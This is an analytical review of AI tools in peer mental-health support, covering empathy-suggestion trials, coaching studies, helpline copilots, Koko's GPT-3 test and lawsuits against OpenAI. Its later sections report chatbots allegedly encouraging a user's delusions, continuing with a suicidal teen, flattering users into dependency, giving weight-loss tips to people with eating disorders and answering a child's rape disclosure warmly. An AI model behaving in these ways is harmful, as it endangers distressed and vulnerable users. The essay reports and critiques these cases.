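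The 26 people who never asked for help had the lowest empathy scores, averaging 1.13. Sharma and colleagues say this suggests that HAILEY could have helped them. However, these 26 scored well below the 161 people who had no AI to consult, so they were probably making less effort to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that such people may have been less engaged.

Without AI, empathy scores fell by 26.0% between the first five replies in a session and the last five, compared with only 5.3% with AI. Sharma and colleagues attribute the decline to "empathy fatigue", in which caring for others wears people out. Boredom seems just as likely after ten posts by strangers. Clicking a button takes little effort, so HAILEY may keep replies warm after the supporter's attention has wandered. The reader would then get a kinder message but could tell less from it about how much the supporter was thinking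 about them.

Few of HAILEY's suggestions were alarming. Of the six flagged items that needed further attention, one was the post with the disguised word "cut", and three involved a swear word in a post or a suggestion. The other two were suggestions. One contained a term related to self-harm, and the other read "It's a bad face", which a volunteer would probably notice made no sense.

### Human, AI or both

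The trial's supplementary material also compares people working alone, people working with HAILEY and PARTNER working alone.

| Who wrote the reply | Empathy score (0 to 6) | How often raters preferred it for empathy | How often raters thought a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.48 | 37.4% | 69.6% |
| Person with HAILEY | 1.77 | 46.9% | 65.4% |
| PARTNER alone | 2.10 | 48.2% | 36.5% |

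Raters liked PARTNER's own replies about as much as those that people wrote with its help, and the classifier scored PARTNER's higher. By either measure, people added no empathy to what the software could express by itself, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that people and AI will improve each other's replies.

The person did make the reply sound human. Sharma and colleagues call this authenticity and conclude that only the combination of person and AI offers both high empathy and high authenticity. But the raters were guessing whether a person or a computer had written the text. Their ratings therefore don't measure sincerity, and a sincere but stilted reply might score low.

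The advantage may also have been temporary. Readers could often tell that GPT-2's text was machine-written, whereas they easily mistake later models' text for a person's. If raters can no longer tell the difference, the reasons for keeping a volunteer are ones this test didn't measure, namely that a person chose to answer the post and could refuse to send a harmful sentence.

Research on other tasks doesn't settle whether people working with AI do better than AI alone. Pham and colleagues cite some studies in which the combination did better than people alone but worse than AI alone, and others in which it did better than both. They did not test AI alone at the Indian helpline. The most informative trial for peer support would use a current model to compare supporters alone, AI alone, and supporters with AI, and would ask the people seeking help which replies made them feel understood.

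### Coaching people between conversations

An AI coach can help someone become more empathic without writing their messages for them. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 968 adults chosen to resemble the US population. Each participant had three text conversations of about four minutes with an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost their job or whose parent had cancer.

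The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first got no training. The second watched two videos by a human expert, totaling 92 seconds. The third got written feedback from an AI coach after each of the first two conversations and could ask it questions. The fourth got both the videos and the coach. The coach didn't help anyone during a conversation, so any improvement came from what people remembered and not from sentences that AI inserted.

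The study measured six behaviours, three to encourage and three to avoid. The table shows how much each kind of training changed them compared with no training, in standard deviations. For the last three behaviours, a negative number is an improvement.

| Behaviour | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Validating their emotions | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
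| Showing understanding | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Dismissing their emotions | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |
| Turning the conversation to oneself | No clear change | −0.22 | No clear change |

Overall scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations with the coach, 0.55 with the videos and 1.26 with both. These effects are much larger than HAILEY's 0.24, but the two studies used different tasks and measures, so the difference doesn't show that coaching works better than assistance. The two very short videos alone raised scores more than half as much as the coach did, and they reduced unsolicited advice just as much. This adds to the suspicion that simple instruction accounts for some of the good replies in the TalkLife trial.

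The two tools also differ in what they treat as a good reply. Kumar and colleagues' coach taught people not to give unsolicited advice, but HAILEY's suggestion about talking to the boss is unsolicited advice.

By a strict test that allows for random variation between conversations, 21.6% of people with the coach reliably improved, compared with 2.9% of those without training. For most people, any change was too small to distinguish from random variation.

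The scoring has a weakness similar to HAILEY's. GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and then scored their conversations, so participants may partly have learned what GPT-4o scores highly. To check, the researchers showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which one in each pair they preferred. The choices largely agreed with GPT-4o's scores.

This is reassuring, though human raters would probably notice less of a difference than the headline figures suggest. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer a conversation after coaching about two-thirds of the time, but their own statistical model implies about 58%. The model predicts that people choose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differ by one point and 65% when they differ by five, and the coach's average benefit was 2.9 points.

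The study also suggests that many people need help with wording more than with caring. How empathic participants considered themselves was almost unrelated to how empathic their messages were. After their conversations, participants rated themselves as having shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much" in 87% of cases, while the AI judge's ratings agreed in only 9% of cases. If this gap is real, a coach may help people express concern they already feel. But these participants were comforting software, and they might have tried harder, or felt more, with a grieving person.

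### Practice tools for volunteer counsellors

Two studies have tested practice tools on people closer to the volunteers who staff peer-support services. Confusingly, both tools are called CARE.

Hsu and colleagues tested their tool, CARE, with 15 volunteers from 7 Cups. Each volunteer had two practice chats in random order, one with CARE's suggestions and one without. Researchers played the support seekers, following scripts based on real conversations, such as one about a student whose partner had moved far away. Volunteers sent 199 messages while suggestions were visible. They clicked on a suggestion before sending 75 of these, and sent 45 of the 75 suggestions unchanged. When they edited a suggestion, they usually kept nearly all of it and added something of their own.

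Twelve of the 15 participants liked being reminded of counselling strategies, and eight said CARE made them more confident. About half thought CARE could disrupt their thinking. One said she kept comparing its answer with the one she had been about to give. Several noticed that the suggestions missed nuances, and a few noticed that CARE had invented details, such as the gender of the person seeking support.

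Another volunteer had expected CARE to be distracting, but found that without it she had to "work a little harder" to come up with everything herself. This could be an early sign of dependence, or it could just mean that the tool was useful. We can't tell which, because the study didn't test whether volunteers wrote better replies after practising with CARE. Most of the volunteers also had years of experience, so their belief that CARE would be especially useful to beginners was mainly a guess.

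In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues measured the skills of 94 people in the United States and Britain who had less than a year's counselling experience, mostly students or graduates in psychology and related subjects. Everyone talked to one simulated patient for 10 minutes, practised with a second for 20 and talked to a third for 10. Half got AI feedback on their messages during the practice. Nobody had feedback in the last conversation, so it tested what they could do alone.

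The share of messages showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among people who practiced without feedback and rose by 5.4 points among those who received it. The rise could be due to chance, but the 15-point difference between the groups is unlikely to be. Feedback therefore seems to have worked mainly by preventing a decline.

Louie and colleagues plausibly attribute that decline to the design of the simulated patients. The patients were sceptical of advice, so novices learned to give less bad advice with or without feedback. But the patients responded in much the same way to warm and cold messages, so novices without feedback had no reason to stay warm.

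People practising without feedback also became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, even as their empathy declined. Sharma and colleagues report that 69.8% of HAILEY's users felt more confident afterwards, and offer this as a sign of its value for training. Greater confidence is therefore poor evidence that a volunteer's replies are getting better, though it might encourage them to answer more posts.

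The benefits of feedback were less clear for other skills. Novices with feedback improved at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said, but not significantly more than novices without it. The study compared AI practice with and without feedback but had no group that practised without AI, so it can't show whether this kind of training works better than role-play with a fellow student.

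### Skill, dependence and authenticity

The experiments with AI coaches provide better evidence of learning than the TalkLife trial because they tested people after the help had stopped. But they did so within minutes, and none of these studies tested whether any learning lasted. Someone who has just read that she gives too much advice can easily hold back in the next conversation, but may have forgotten the feedback by the following week.

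There is more reason to worry that AI will weaken people's skills when it helps them as they write. Louie and colleagues cite research in which suggestions given mid-task distracted learners and made them rely on the help, so they sometimes did worse once it was gone. They designed their tool to comment only after the learner had sent a message, as a human supervisor would. HAILEY falls between these approaches because it usually edits a draft the supporter has already begun. One participant in the TalkLife trial realised from HAILEY's suggestions that she tended to offer solutions before showing empathy, and said she would work on it.

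People who use live suggestions at work often believe they are learning. At the Indian crisis helpline, 69.6% of the counsellors whom Pham and colleagues surveyed said the software had improved their skills, and 7.1% disagreed. Agreement was slightly stronger among the newest counsellors than among the most experienced, as we would expect if beginners had more to learn. But the studies by Kumar and by Louie both found that people judge their own skills badly. One helpline counsellor also feared being unprepared for telephone calls, where no software would draft the sentences.

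A service could test whether volunteers become dependent on AI by randomly assigning new ones to live suggestions, coaching or neither, withdrawing the AI after a month and comparing the replies they then write alone. The fear of dependence would be justified if those who had live suggestions did worse than those who never had AI, while better replies would mean that HAILEY trains volunteers as well as helping them write.

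Coaching has a clearer advantage in authenticity. A coached supporter still has to read the post, decide what matters and choose the words, so her message still shows the effort that Perry thinks recipients value. Kumar and colleagues found little sign that coached participants had begun to sound like machines. The participants repeated a whole phrase recommended by the coach in only 1.3% of conversations, although short fragments such as "it sounds like" were common. Their messages varied far more than those of four AI models given the same task.

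Coaching may also be safer for seekers. A supporter who gets bad advice from a coach has time to forget, question or adapt it before she next talks to someone in distress, whereas she can add a bad sentence from HAILEY to her reply with one click. But bad coaching could do more lasting damage, because a supporter who has learned the wrong lesson may apply it to everyone she talks to.

Volunteers have to make time for coaching, and one volunteer in Hsu and colleagues' study said that some people on 7 Cups don't put in the time for the training it already offers. HAILEY's live suggestions require no preparation and can improve a reply while someone is writing it. On a platform where many people answer a few posts and never return, live suggestions might reach far more seekers, even if coaching does more for each volunteer who completes it.

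## AI in working peer-support services

The TalkLife trial removed posts about suicide and self-harm before any volunteer saw them. A working service can hide such posts from some readers, but it can't turn away everyone who writes them, because these people may need an answer most. Sharma and colleagues call peer support "relatively lower-risk", but that has to be true for the people who use these services and for those who answer them.

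### How often people disclose suicidal thoughts

Lind, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *When "Self-Harm" Means "Suicide"*, analysed 575,261 posts that people aged 13 to 24 had labelled "Self Harm" on a large, unnamed peer-support platform. The researchers used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds themes from words that tend to occur together, to identify the dominant theme in each person's posts. For 42% of people, that theme was self-injury without suicidal intent, and for 39% it was morbid or suicidal.

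That 39% is a loose figure, because a theme counted as morbid if its 20 most typical words included a word such as "death". "Philosophical thoughts" counted, for example. A stricter figure is 13%, the share of people whose posts mostly fell under "hopeless suicide". This was the most common theme, and its typical words included "goodbye", "worthless" and "ready".

Helplines count conversations instead of people. *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* covers chats at SAHAR, the Israeli service. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) covers the Indian crisis helpline before its counsellors had AI.

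| Service | Who answers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed platform, "Self Harm" category | Other users | People whose posts were mainly morbid or suicidal | 44,422 of 112,626 (39%) |
| SAHAR, Israel | Trained volunteers | Chats in which someone expressed suicidal thoughts | 3,097 of 17,564 (18%) |
| Vandrevala Foundation helpline, India | Trained volunteers and staff | Conversations in which suicidal thoughts were a concern | 12,005 of 75,777 (16%) |

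Some peer support exists only for people at risk of suicide. *Lived experience peer support programs for suicide prevention* describes a German message board where 54% of the users surveyed had attempted suicide.

None of these figures gives the rate for TalkLife or 7 Cups as a whole, where many people write about exams or a break-up. People with suicidal thoughts also aren't always in immediate danger. But Lind and colleagues cite research in which people who sought help online for self-injury had injured themselves more severely and more recently than those who didn't.

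The platform's design also made users in danger harder to identify. Users had to choose one label for each post, and Lind and colleagues suspect that suicidal people chose "Self Harm" because no other label fit better. A service that switched AI off only in a section for suicidal users would have missed them. The posts were also very short, with a median of 15 terms, and gave little detail about what had happened. Neither a volunteer nor a language model can judge danger well from a phrase like "can't do this anymore" without that detail.

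### Who answers, and who is watching

Supervision varies across services as much as risk does. At SAHAR, a licensed mental health professional supervises every shift and advises volunteers on difficult chats. *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (2025) describes several arrangements in Singapore, including a moderated forum where both professionals and volunteers answer, and a private Discord community that can refer people to other services.

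7 Cups asks slightly more of its volunteers than TalkLife does. Its online course in active listening includes videos, role-play and a quiz, according to *Digital Peer-Support Platform (7Cups) as an Adjunct Treatment*. The Investigative Journalism Bureau, a Canadian newsroom, reports that volunteers can be as young as 15 and that one started volunteering after a 10-minute quiz. Colleges buy the service because it typically costs less than a dollar per student per year.

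Rebecca Ruiz, a journalist who investigated 7 Cups, found that almost anyone could join. She told Blum (2024), in *How a Mashable senior reporter exposed hidden dangers*, that she had lost count of the fake accounts she made there, some as an adult and some as a child. She learned that people had told vulnerable users to kill themselves, and that the platform exposed teenagers to exploitation. She blames commercial pressure, saying that a platform needs many users to attract employers and insurers, and that identity checks put users off. Her reporting doesn't show how common the abuse was among the roughly one million people 7 Cups serves each month.

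AI that makes replies more empathic does not stop a volunteer who wants to hurt someone, and might even help him sound trustworthy. Software that blocks abusive messages before delivery could improve safety more than software that adds a kind sentence to well-meant ones.

### Benefits and harms of using these services

People who use 7 Cups often like it. Hsu and colleagues cite a survey in which users who had also had psychotherapy rated the volunteers' support as equally helpful, though the survey probably missed people who had left 7 Cups because they found it useless. Some users valued the volunteers because they were unpaid, and one said that "you got someone who cares enough to listen". This is Perry's argument about effort from the recipient's side, and it suggests that such users might feel less cared for if they learned that the listener had clicked on a suggested reply.

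*Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App* (Kruzan, Whitlock and Bazarova, 2021) provides the closest evidence about recovery on TalkLife itself. It combined surveys of 268 users who had posted about self-injury with records of their activity on the app. More active users were less likely to report thoughts of self-injury. Users who posted material that needed a trigger warning were more likely to report injuring themselves, with an odds ratio of 5.37, but the confidence interval runs from 1.25 to 23.05, so the association could be slight or very large. Viewing such material was associated with both a stronger intention to self-injure and a greater ability to resist.

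These associations don't show that TalkLife helped or harmed anyone. The surveys and the records covered the same week, so a woman who posted about cutting herself may have posted after the injury rather than before it. People may also use the app less when they feel worse, which would make activity look protective.

Users of ordinary social media also report both benefit and harm. In an Australian survey, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, 145 respondents had posted about self-harm or suicide. About a third said that posting had stopped them from harming themselves, while 26% said it had increased their desire to do so. A service that helps some people and harms others can't simply be called low-risk, although its users might fare worse with nowhere to write.

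### What experts noticed that supporters did not

Volunteers can reject a bad suggestion only if they can tell what is wrong with it. The study by Sim and colleagues in Singapore tested this indirectly by collecting supporters' accounts of their conversations and experts' views of the same conversations.

GPT-4o played a client anxious about school, friends and the future. After each of the client's messages, the supporter could choose from three AI suggestions: an open question, an acknowledgement of feeling or reassurance, such as "You're not alone in these feelings". Nine of the 12 supporters used them. They edited a suggestion 21 times, combined several 9 times and sent one unchanged only 6 times, so few accepted the AI's words without thought.

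The supporters mostly believed they were holding back from giving advice. Three described trying to make the client feel that they were "in it together". But the experts said that one of those three conversations moved too fast and resembled coaching, another turned into a string of questions, and in the third the supporter seemed to mistake the client's agreement for progress. The experts often complained of premature advice in the other conversations too. One supporter sounded so scripted that an expert wondered whether the researchers had planted an AI to test him.

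The gap between supporters' and experts' judgments of the replies may be smaller than it looks. Sim and colleagues never asked supporters to rate their own replies, and only one expert reviewed each conversation, so another expert might have rated it more favorably. The simulated client also accepted suggestions too readily and thanked supporters for them. One expert found it implausible that a distressed person would become "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. Such a quick change would give supporters good reason to think their advice was sound.

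Even so, someone who gives advice too early is unlikely to delete an AI suggestion that does the same. The software can make this mistake too. Counsellors at the Indian helpline complained that their AI copilot, which drafts replies on request, jumped to coping techniques "way too soon". Having a helper and an AI system check each other adds little protection when both make the same mistake.

The supporters in Singapore did notice other problems. Four said that suggestions didn't fit the conversation, and one worried that telling a client "you are not alone" too early could make the client dependent. But these supporters were trained and had an average of 3.6 years' experience. Untrained volunteers would probably notice fewer problems, though nobody has run the same comparison with them.

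### What peer supporters would hand to AI

Sim and Choo (2026), in *I'm Not Able to Be There for You*, interviewed 20 trained peer supporters in Singapore about their work. Thirteen had been through burnout, mental illness or suicidal thoughts themselves, and some volunteered because of it. That experience also made the work harder to leave behind. One said she went over her words three or four times before sending them, for fear of making things worse. Another had learned to tell people, "I'm sorry, I'm not able to be there for you", when she was struggling too.

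Many peer supporters decided alone when to break confidentiality or refer someone to a professional. Some organisations gave them a supervisor and a clear procedure, and one used colour-coded check-ins that let people step back without embarrassment. Others did little beyond reminding supporters to look after themselves.

The peer supporters were willing to let AI suggest phrasing, draft templates they could edit and summarise earlier conversations, but they didn't want it to make decisions or replace people. One supporter thought AI might help people whose distress was between one and three on a scale of one to ten. She said that anyone in a worse state would see the words but "won't be reading".

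Her rule is sensible, but somebody has to place each person on the scale, and supporters fear misjudging danger, which the experts found them doing. A client who wants to "escape from all these" might be a three or a nine. Sim and Choo make the related point that if AI shapes a reply and the reply does harm, the volunteer still has to detect the mistake and live with it. On this view, a tool that writes warmer sentences may not ease a supporter's heaviest burden, while one that brought in a supervisor at the right moment would relieve it.

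### Koko's experiment with its users

In October 2022, the peer-support service Koko let users draft their replies to one another with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The person helping could edit, send or reject each draft. On 6 January 2023, co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* quotes the thread, in which Morris said about 30,000 messages had involved GPT-3.

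Morris reported that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those people had written alone, and that response times halved to well under a minute. Koko still ended the experiment within days. Morris tweeted that it "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress and told them afterwards.

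Morris then gave a different explanation in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. He said the "people" who had learned about the machine were himself and his team. According to him, users had known from the start, because Koko explained the feature when they joined and each AI-assisted message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He said he had stopped because the messages "felt kind of sterile" and he had begun to recognise their formula.

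If Morris's second account is right, recipients liked the messages but the team running the service did not, which makes sense because only the team saw enough replies to notice the template. Recipients would also have given higher ratings to messages openly labelled as partly AI. This is compatible with the experiments on source labels, which compared the same kind of text under different labels. In the service, better wording and a faster answer may have outweighed the penalty for the AI label.

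The second account doesn't settle the dispute over consent, because someone who learns from a note on a message that AI helped write it has already received the message without being able to choose whether to take part in a test. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist, called for clear consent and an independent review in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*. The article reports that most of the roughly 1,200 people who replied to Morris took the same side. Gizmodo reports that Koko neither needed nor received approval from an ethics board, because it was a private organisation working outside formal medical care. Morris conceded that whether such work should go through ethical review is an important question.

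Koko's test of GPT-3 had no randomised control group, so its ratings don't show that the AI improved replies. Helpers decided when to use the AI, and they may have chosen it for posts that were easier to answer. Suppose, for illustration, that replies to easy posts get an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 and replies to hard ones get 3.5, whoever writes them. If 80% of AI-assisted replies but only 40% of unaided replies went to easy posts, their average ratings would be 4.3 and 3.9. The AI would appear to add 0.4 points even though it made no difference. Only random assignment could rule out this kind of bias.

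### A copilot on a crisis helpline

The Indian helpline has used AI for far longer than Koko did. It is a free service that runs on WhatsApp 24 hours a day. On 8 March 2025 it gave its counsellors an AI copilot, and Pham and colleagues report that more than 200 counsellors have since sent over a million messages in conversations where the copilot was available. A counsellor can ask for a draft at any point, and nothing goes to the client unless the counsellor sends it.

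In a survey, 98.2% of counsellors called the copilot helpful, and 78.6% said it reduced their stress. They work through long accounts of trauma, often in several chats at once, and one said that the tool "gives a moment to think". Sometimes the copilot helped with substance as well as wording. One counsellor said her "whole perspective changed" when she read in a draft that a client's husband was absent, which she had overlooked.

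The 98.2% comes from a favourable group, because Pham and colleagues surveyed only counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, which left out anyone who gave up sooner. The interviews, which included people who rarely used it, were more mixed. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees raised worries about authenticity, and one said of the drafts, "They're still not my sentences".

Counsellors disagreed most about how useful the copilot was with suicidal or self-injuring clients, where mistakes are most serious. In response to a question about where it was most and least useful, 19.6% said it helped most with these clients, and 14.3% said it helped least. Some valued its reminders to check on safety, but a newer counsellor said she gave such clients her full attention and could write a better reply than the one she would be waiting for the copilot to produce.

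The copilot also complicates how counsellors reassure clients that they aren't talking to AI. Shah and colleagues found 1,157 earlier conversations in which clients suspected they were, although the counsellors weren't using any. Clients became suspicious when counsellors didn't answer their questions directly, repeated themselves or sounded impersonal. Most counsellors responded with something like "I assure you; this is not ai!", and 55% of those clients then became less suspicious. When counsellors changed the subject instead, about half of the clients persisted, got frustrated or left.

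A counsellor who has just sent an AI draft can no longer honestly give that assurance. She could say that she is a person who sometimes uses software to help with wording, but nobody has tested how a frightened client would react. This disclosure would matter most to the clients who had said they wanted a human, while only two of the 1,157 had said they wanted AI.

Pham and colleagues nevertheless suggest that clients who are willing to talk to AI could have a fully automated service, with human help available if needed, while human counsellors helped everyone else. With fewer clients and less need to hurry, counsellors could use AI for prompts and training instead of whole drafts. Giving clients a choice would answer the charge of deception, but for some of the helpline's clients AI would then replace counsellors instead of assisting them. The choice would also be less free if clients had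 to wait a long time for a person.

### What a service can learn without a control group

Pham and colleagues measured what counsellors thought and did. They did not measure whether clients felt understood or recovered. Their study can show that a copilot is practical on a busy helpline, what counsellors change in its drafts and why some avoid it. Laboratory experiments can't show this, because their volunteers answer a set of old posts and don't have to handle several live chats at once late at night.

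Observation can also reveal serious harm. If a reviewer finds that a volunteer sent a suicidal person an AI-drafted message that encouraged suicide, the service doesn't need a control group to know that something has gone wrong. But somebody has to read the messages, because the person harmed may never come back to complain.

Benefit is much harder to observe, because distressed people often feel better after any conversation, and a helpline that introduces AI may change its training or staffing in the same months. A service could get clearer evidence by switching the copilot on for randomly chosen shifts and asking every client afterwards whether they felt understood. A week later, it could contact the clients who had agreed to a follow-up and ask how they were. Such a trial is feasible even where the stakes are high, since Pham and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a recommender system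 for suicide-prevention helplines.

### AI behind the conversation

Some services use AI in ways that don't involve showing its writing to the person seeking help. The Social Science Research Council describes helpline software that scans messages for signs of high risk so that the most urgent cases reach a counsellor sooner. This could save a life when the queue is long. But the software can make the same mistakes as the phrase filter in the TalkLife trial, and a person at high risk whose message lacks the expected words has to wait longer.

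AI can also take over paperwork. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes tools being developed for Aselo, an open-source helpline system, that draft counsellors' records of their conversations to leave more time for callers. An error in a record is less immediately dangerous than one in a message to a caller, though it may mislead the next counsellor who reads it.

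AI can also be used for training, as in the practice tool for 7 Cups. Researchers working with Crisis Text Line, an American text service, are trying to predict which volunteers' conversational skills will improve over time. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) describes this work as a first step towards supporting every volunteer, whatever the prediction. A service with too few supervisors could use the same prediction to give the most help to the volunteers who need it, or to decide which ones to let go.

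## Reported harms and the rules that followed

Many more people now take their troubles to a chatbot, with no volunteer or counsellor in the conversation, than to a service like 7 Cups. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. According to The Washington Times (2026), 19.2% of them had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That represents about 8.2 million young people, and most had told nobody.

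Estimates for adults vary, partly because surveys measure different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) covers emotional support, KFF (2026) covers mental health information or advice, and Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* covers any use for mental health or wellbeing.

| Survey | Adults surveyed | Use of chatbots or other AI tools | Share |
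|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF | US, February to March 2026 | Mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |
| KFF | The same | Talking through personal concerns, as with a companion | 9% |
| Mental Health UK | UK, October to November 2025 | Supporting mental health or wellbeing | 37% |

The 9% and 10% figures are probably the best estimates of how many American adults use a chatbot as they might use a peer supporter, since the higher figures include people who only looked up a symptom.

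Many users have few alternatives. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. In England, only about half of people with common mental health problems receive treatment, usually medication, according to the Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026). Young people use chatbots for support more than their elders do, but Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness.

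### Suicide, delusions, dependency and delay

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), his parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they treat ChatGPT as a dangerous product rather than a negligent therapist, and their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

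OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still carry on talking. A helpline counsellor whose advice had failed that often would be expected to try something else, such as bringing in a supervisor.

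A second case concerns delusions. In July, Carroll (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* on a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, which appears to describe the same suit, adds that he had shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, which allegedly drove him deeper into them. Someone in a manic state may be elated and full of plans, so a listener who matches that enthusiasm can do serious harm.

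These claims remain allegations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that California's courts have combined many of the private suits into a single proceeding. More suits were filed in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, announced by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who are still finding out whether the company can be held legally responsible.

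Dependency is harder to document than a death, but eight state attorneys general allege it in suits they filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that the company used flattery and imitated human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent. If this is true, the warmth that raters reward in experiments on single replies is also part of the harm. A reply can deserve its high score for empathy and still add to dependency when it is one of two hundred that a person receives in an evening.

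Evidence that chatbots delay people from getting help is mixed. Some therapists surveyed by Blease and colleagues blamed chatbots for such delays. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His illness was physical, but the mechanism would be the same for depression. In KFF's poll, only 42% of people who had used AI for mental health advice later saw a mental health professional. Some of the other 58% didn't need a professional and others couldn't afford one, so the figure doesn't show that AI kept them away.

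In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association announced it would close its helpline, which relied largely on volunteers, and pointed people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. It soon took Tessa offline because, as Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues recount, the chatbot had given weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders. Such tips might be harmless to most people, but a volunteer who had recovered from anorexia would probably have known not to give them to someone with an eating disorder.

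### Testing chatbots with people in crisis

Researchers can test how a chatbot handles a crisis before anyone is hurt. In one early test that Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues describe, a user pretending to be a child told a mental health chatbot that they had been raped. The chatbot replied that this showed "how much you care" about connection and called it "really kind of beautiful". That reply would have suited someone who was missing a friend, but the software had evidently failed to detect that the message described a child in danger.

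Later chatbots make subtler mistakes. In 2025, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions related to suicide that clinicians had already sorted by risk, repeating each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, but they didn't reliably distinguish between the middle risk levels, where a human helper would also most want a second opinion.

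In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in its own tests an updated GPT-5 had behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company itself decided what counted as good behaviour. It also chose conversations in which its models tended to fail, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

Newer models have since replaced all of these and may well do better. A test of single questions would still miss the failure alleged in the Raine case, which built up over months. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A better test would simulate a user over weeks of conversation and check whether the chatbot still detects a warning sign after hundreds of friendly messages.

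### How often does harm occur?

Lawsuits and case reports can show that a kind of harm is possible, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well. They also can't easily show what would have happened if the person hadn't used AI. If AI had no effect on suicide, and people who asked it for mental health advice were at average risk, then by KFF's figure about 16% of American adults who died by suicide would still have asked AI for such advice in the year before. That would be several thousand deaths a year, and many of the families would find distressing conversations.

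The number of harms could also be much larger than the number of lawsuits. Families may never see the conversations, and someone who gradually stops phoning her friends is unlikely to sue.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT helped, made worse or didn't affect.

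Surveys collect users' own reports of harm, but these reports have problems too. In Mental Health UK's poll, 11% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said that this had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. Taken literally, that is about 4% of all UK adults, several times the share who have a psychotic disorder in any year. Some respondents probably meant something milder or answered carelessly. In the same poll, 9% of users blamed chatbots for thoughts of suicide or self-harm, while 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. Anyone who cites the 9% as evidence of harm should also cite the 20% as evidence of benefit, though neither figure is very reliable.

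Some specialists think talk of "AI psychosis" is overstated for a different reason. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, has pointed out that the reported cases almost all involve delusions, without the hallucinations and disordered thinking that psychosis often includes. Becoming ill may also lead people to use chatbots more, rather than the reverse, as may have happened with the Korean patients who talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed.

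This is a good objection to the claim that chatbots are making healthy people psychotic in large numbers, but a weaker defence in individual cases. The plaintiff in the July suit already had bipolar disorder, but that doesn't excuse a chatbot that encouraged his delusions, any more than it would excuse a therapist who did so. To find out how much chatbots add to the risk, researchers would need to link people's chat records to their medical histories, with consent, and see whether heavy use tends to come before a relapse or after it has begun.

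None of these cases compares AI alone with AI that helps a person. The lack of similar lawsuits over assisted peer support is weak evidence that it is safer, since far fewer people have received it and many of them would not know that AI was involved.

### The American Psychological Association's advice

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) advises people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, and accepts them only as a "supportive adjunct, not substitute, to an ongoing therapeutic relationship". This advice is sensible for people who have a therapist but offers less to those who don't, although the advisory recognises that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people in unsafe homes.

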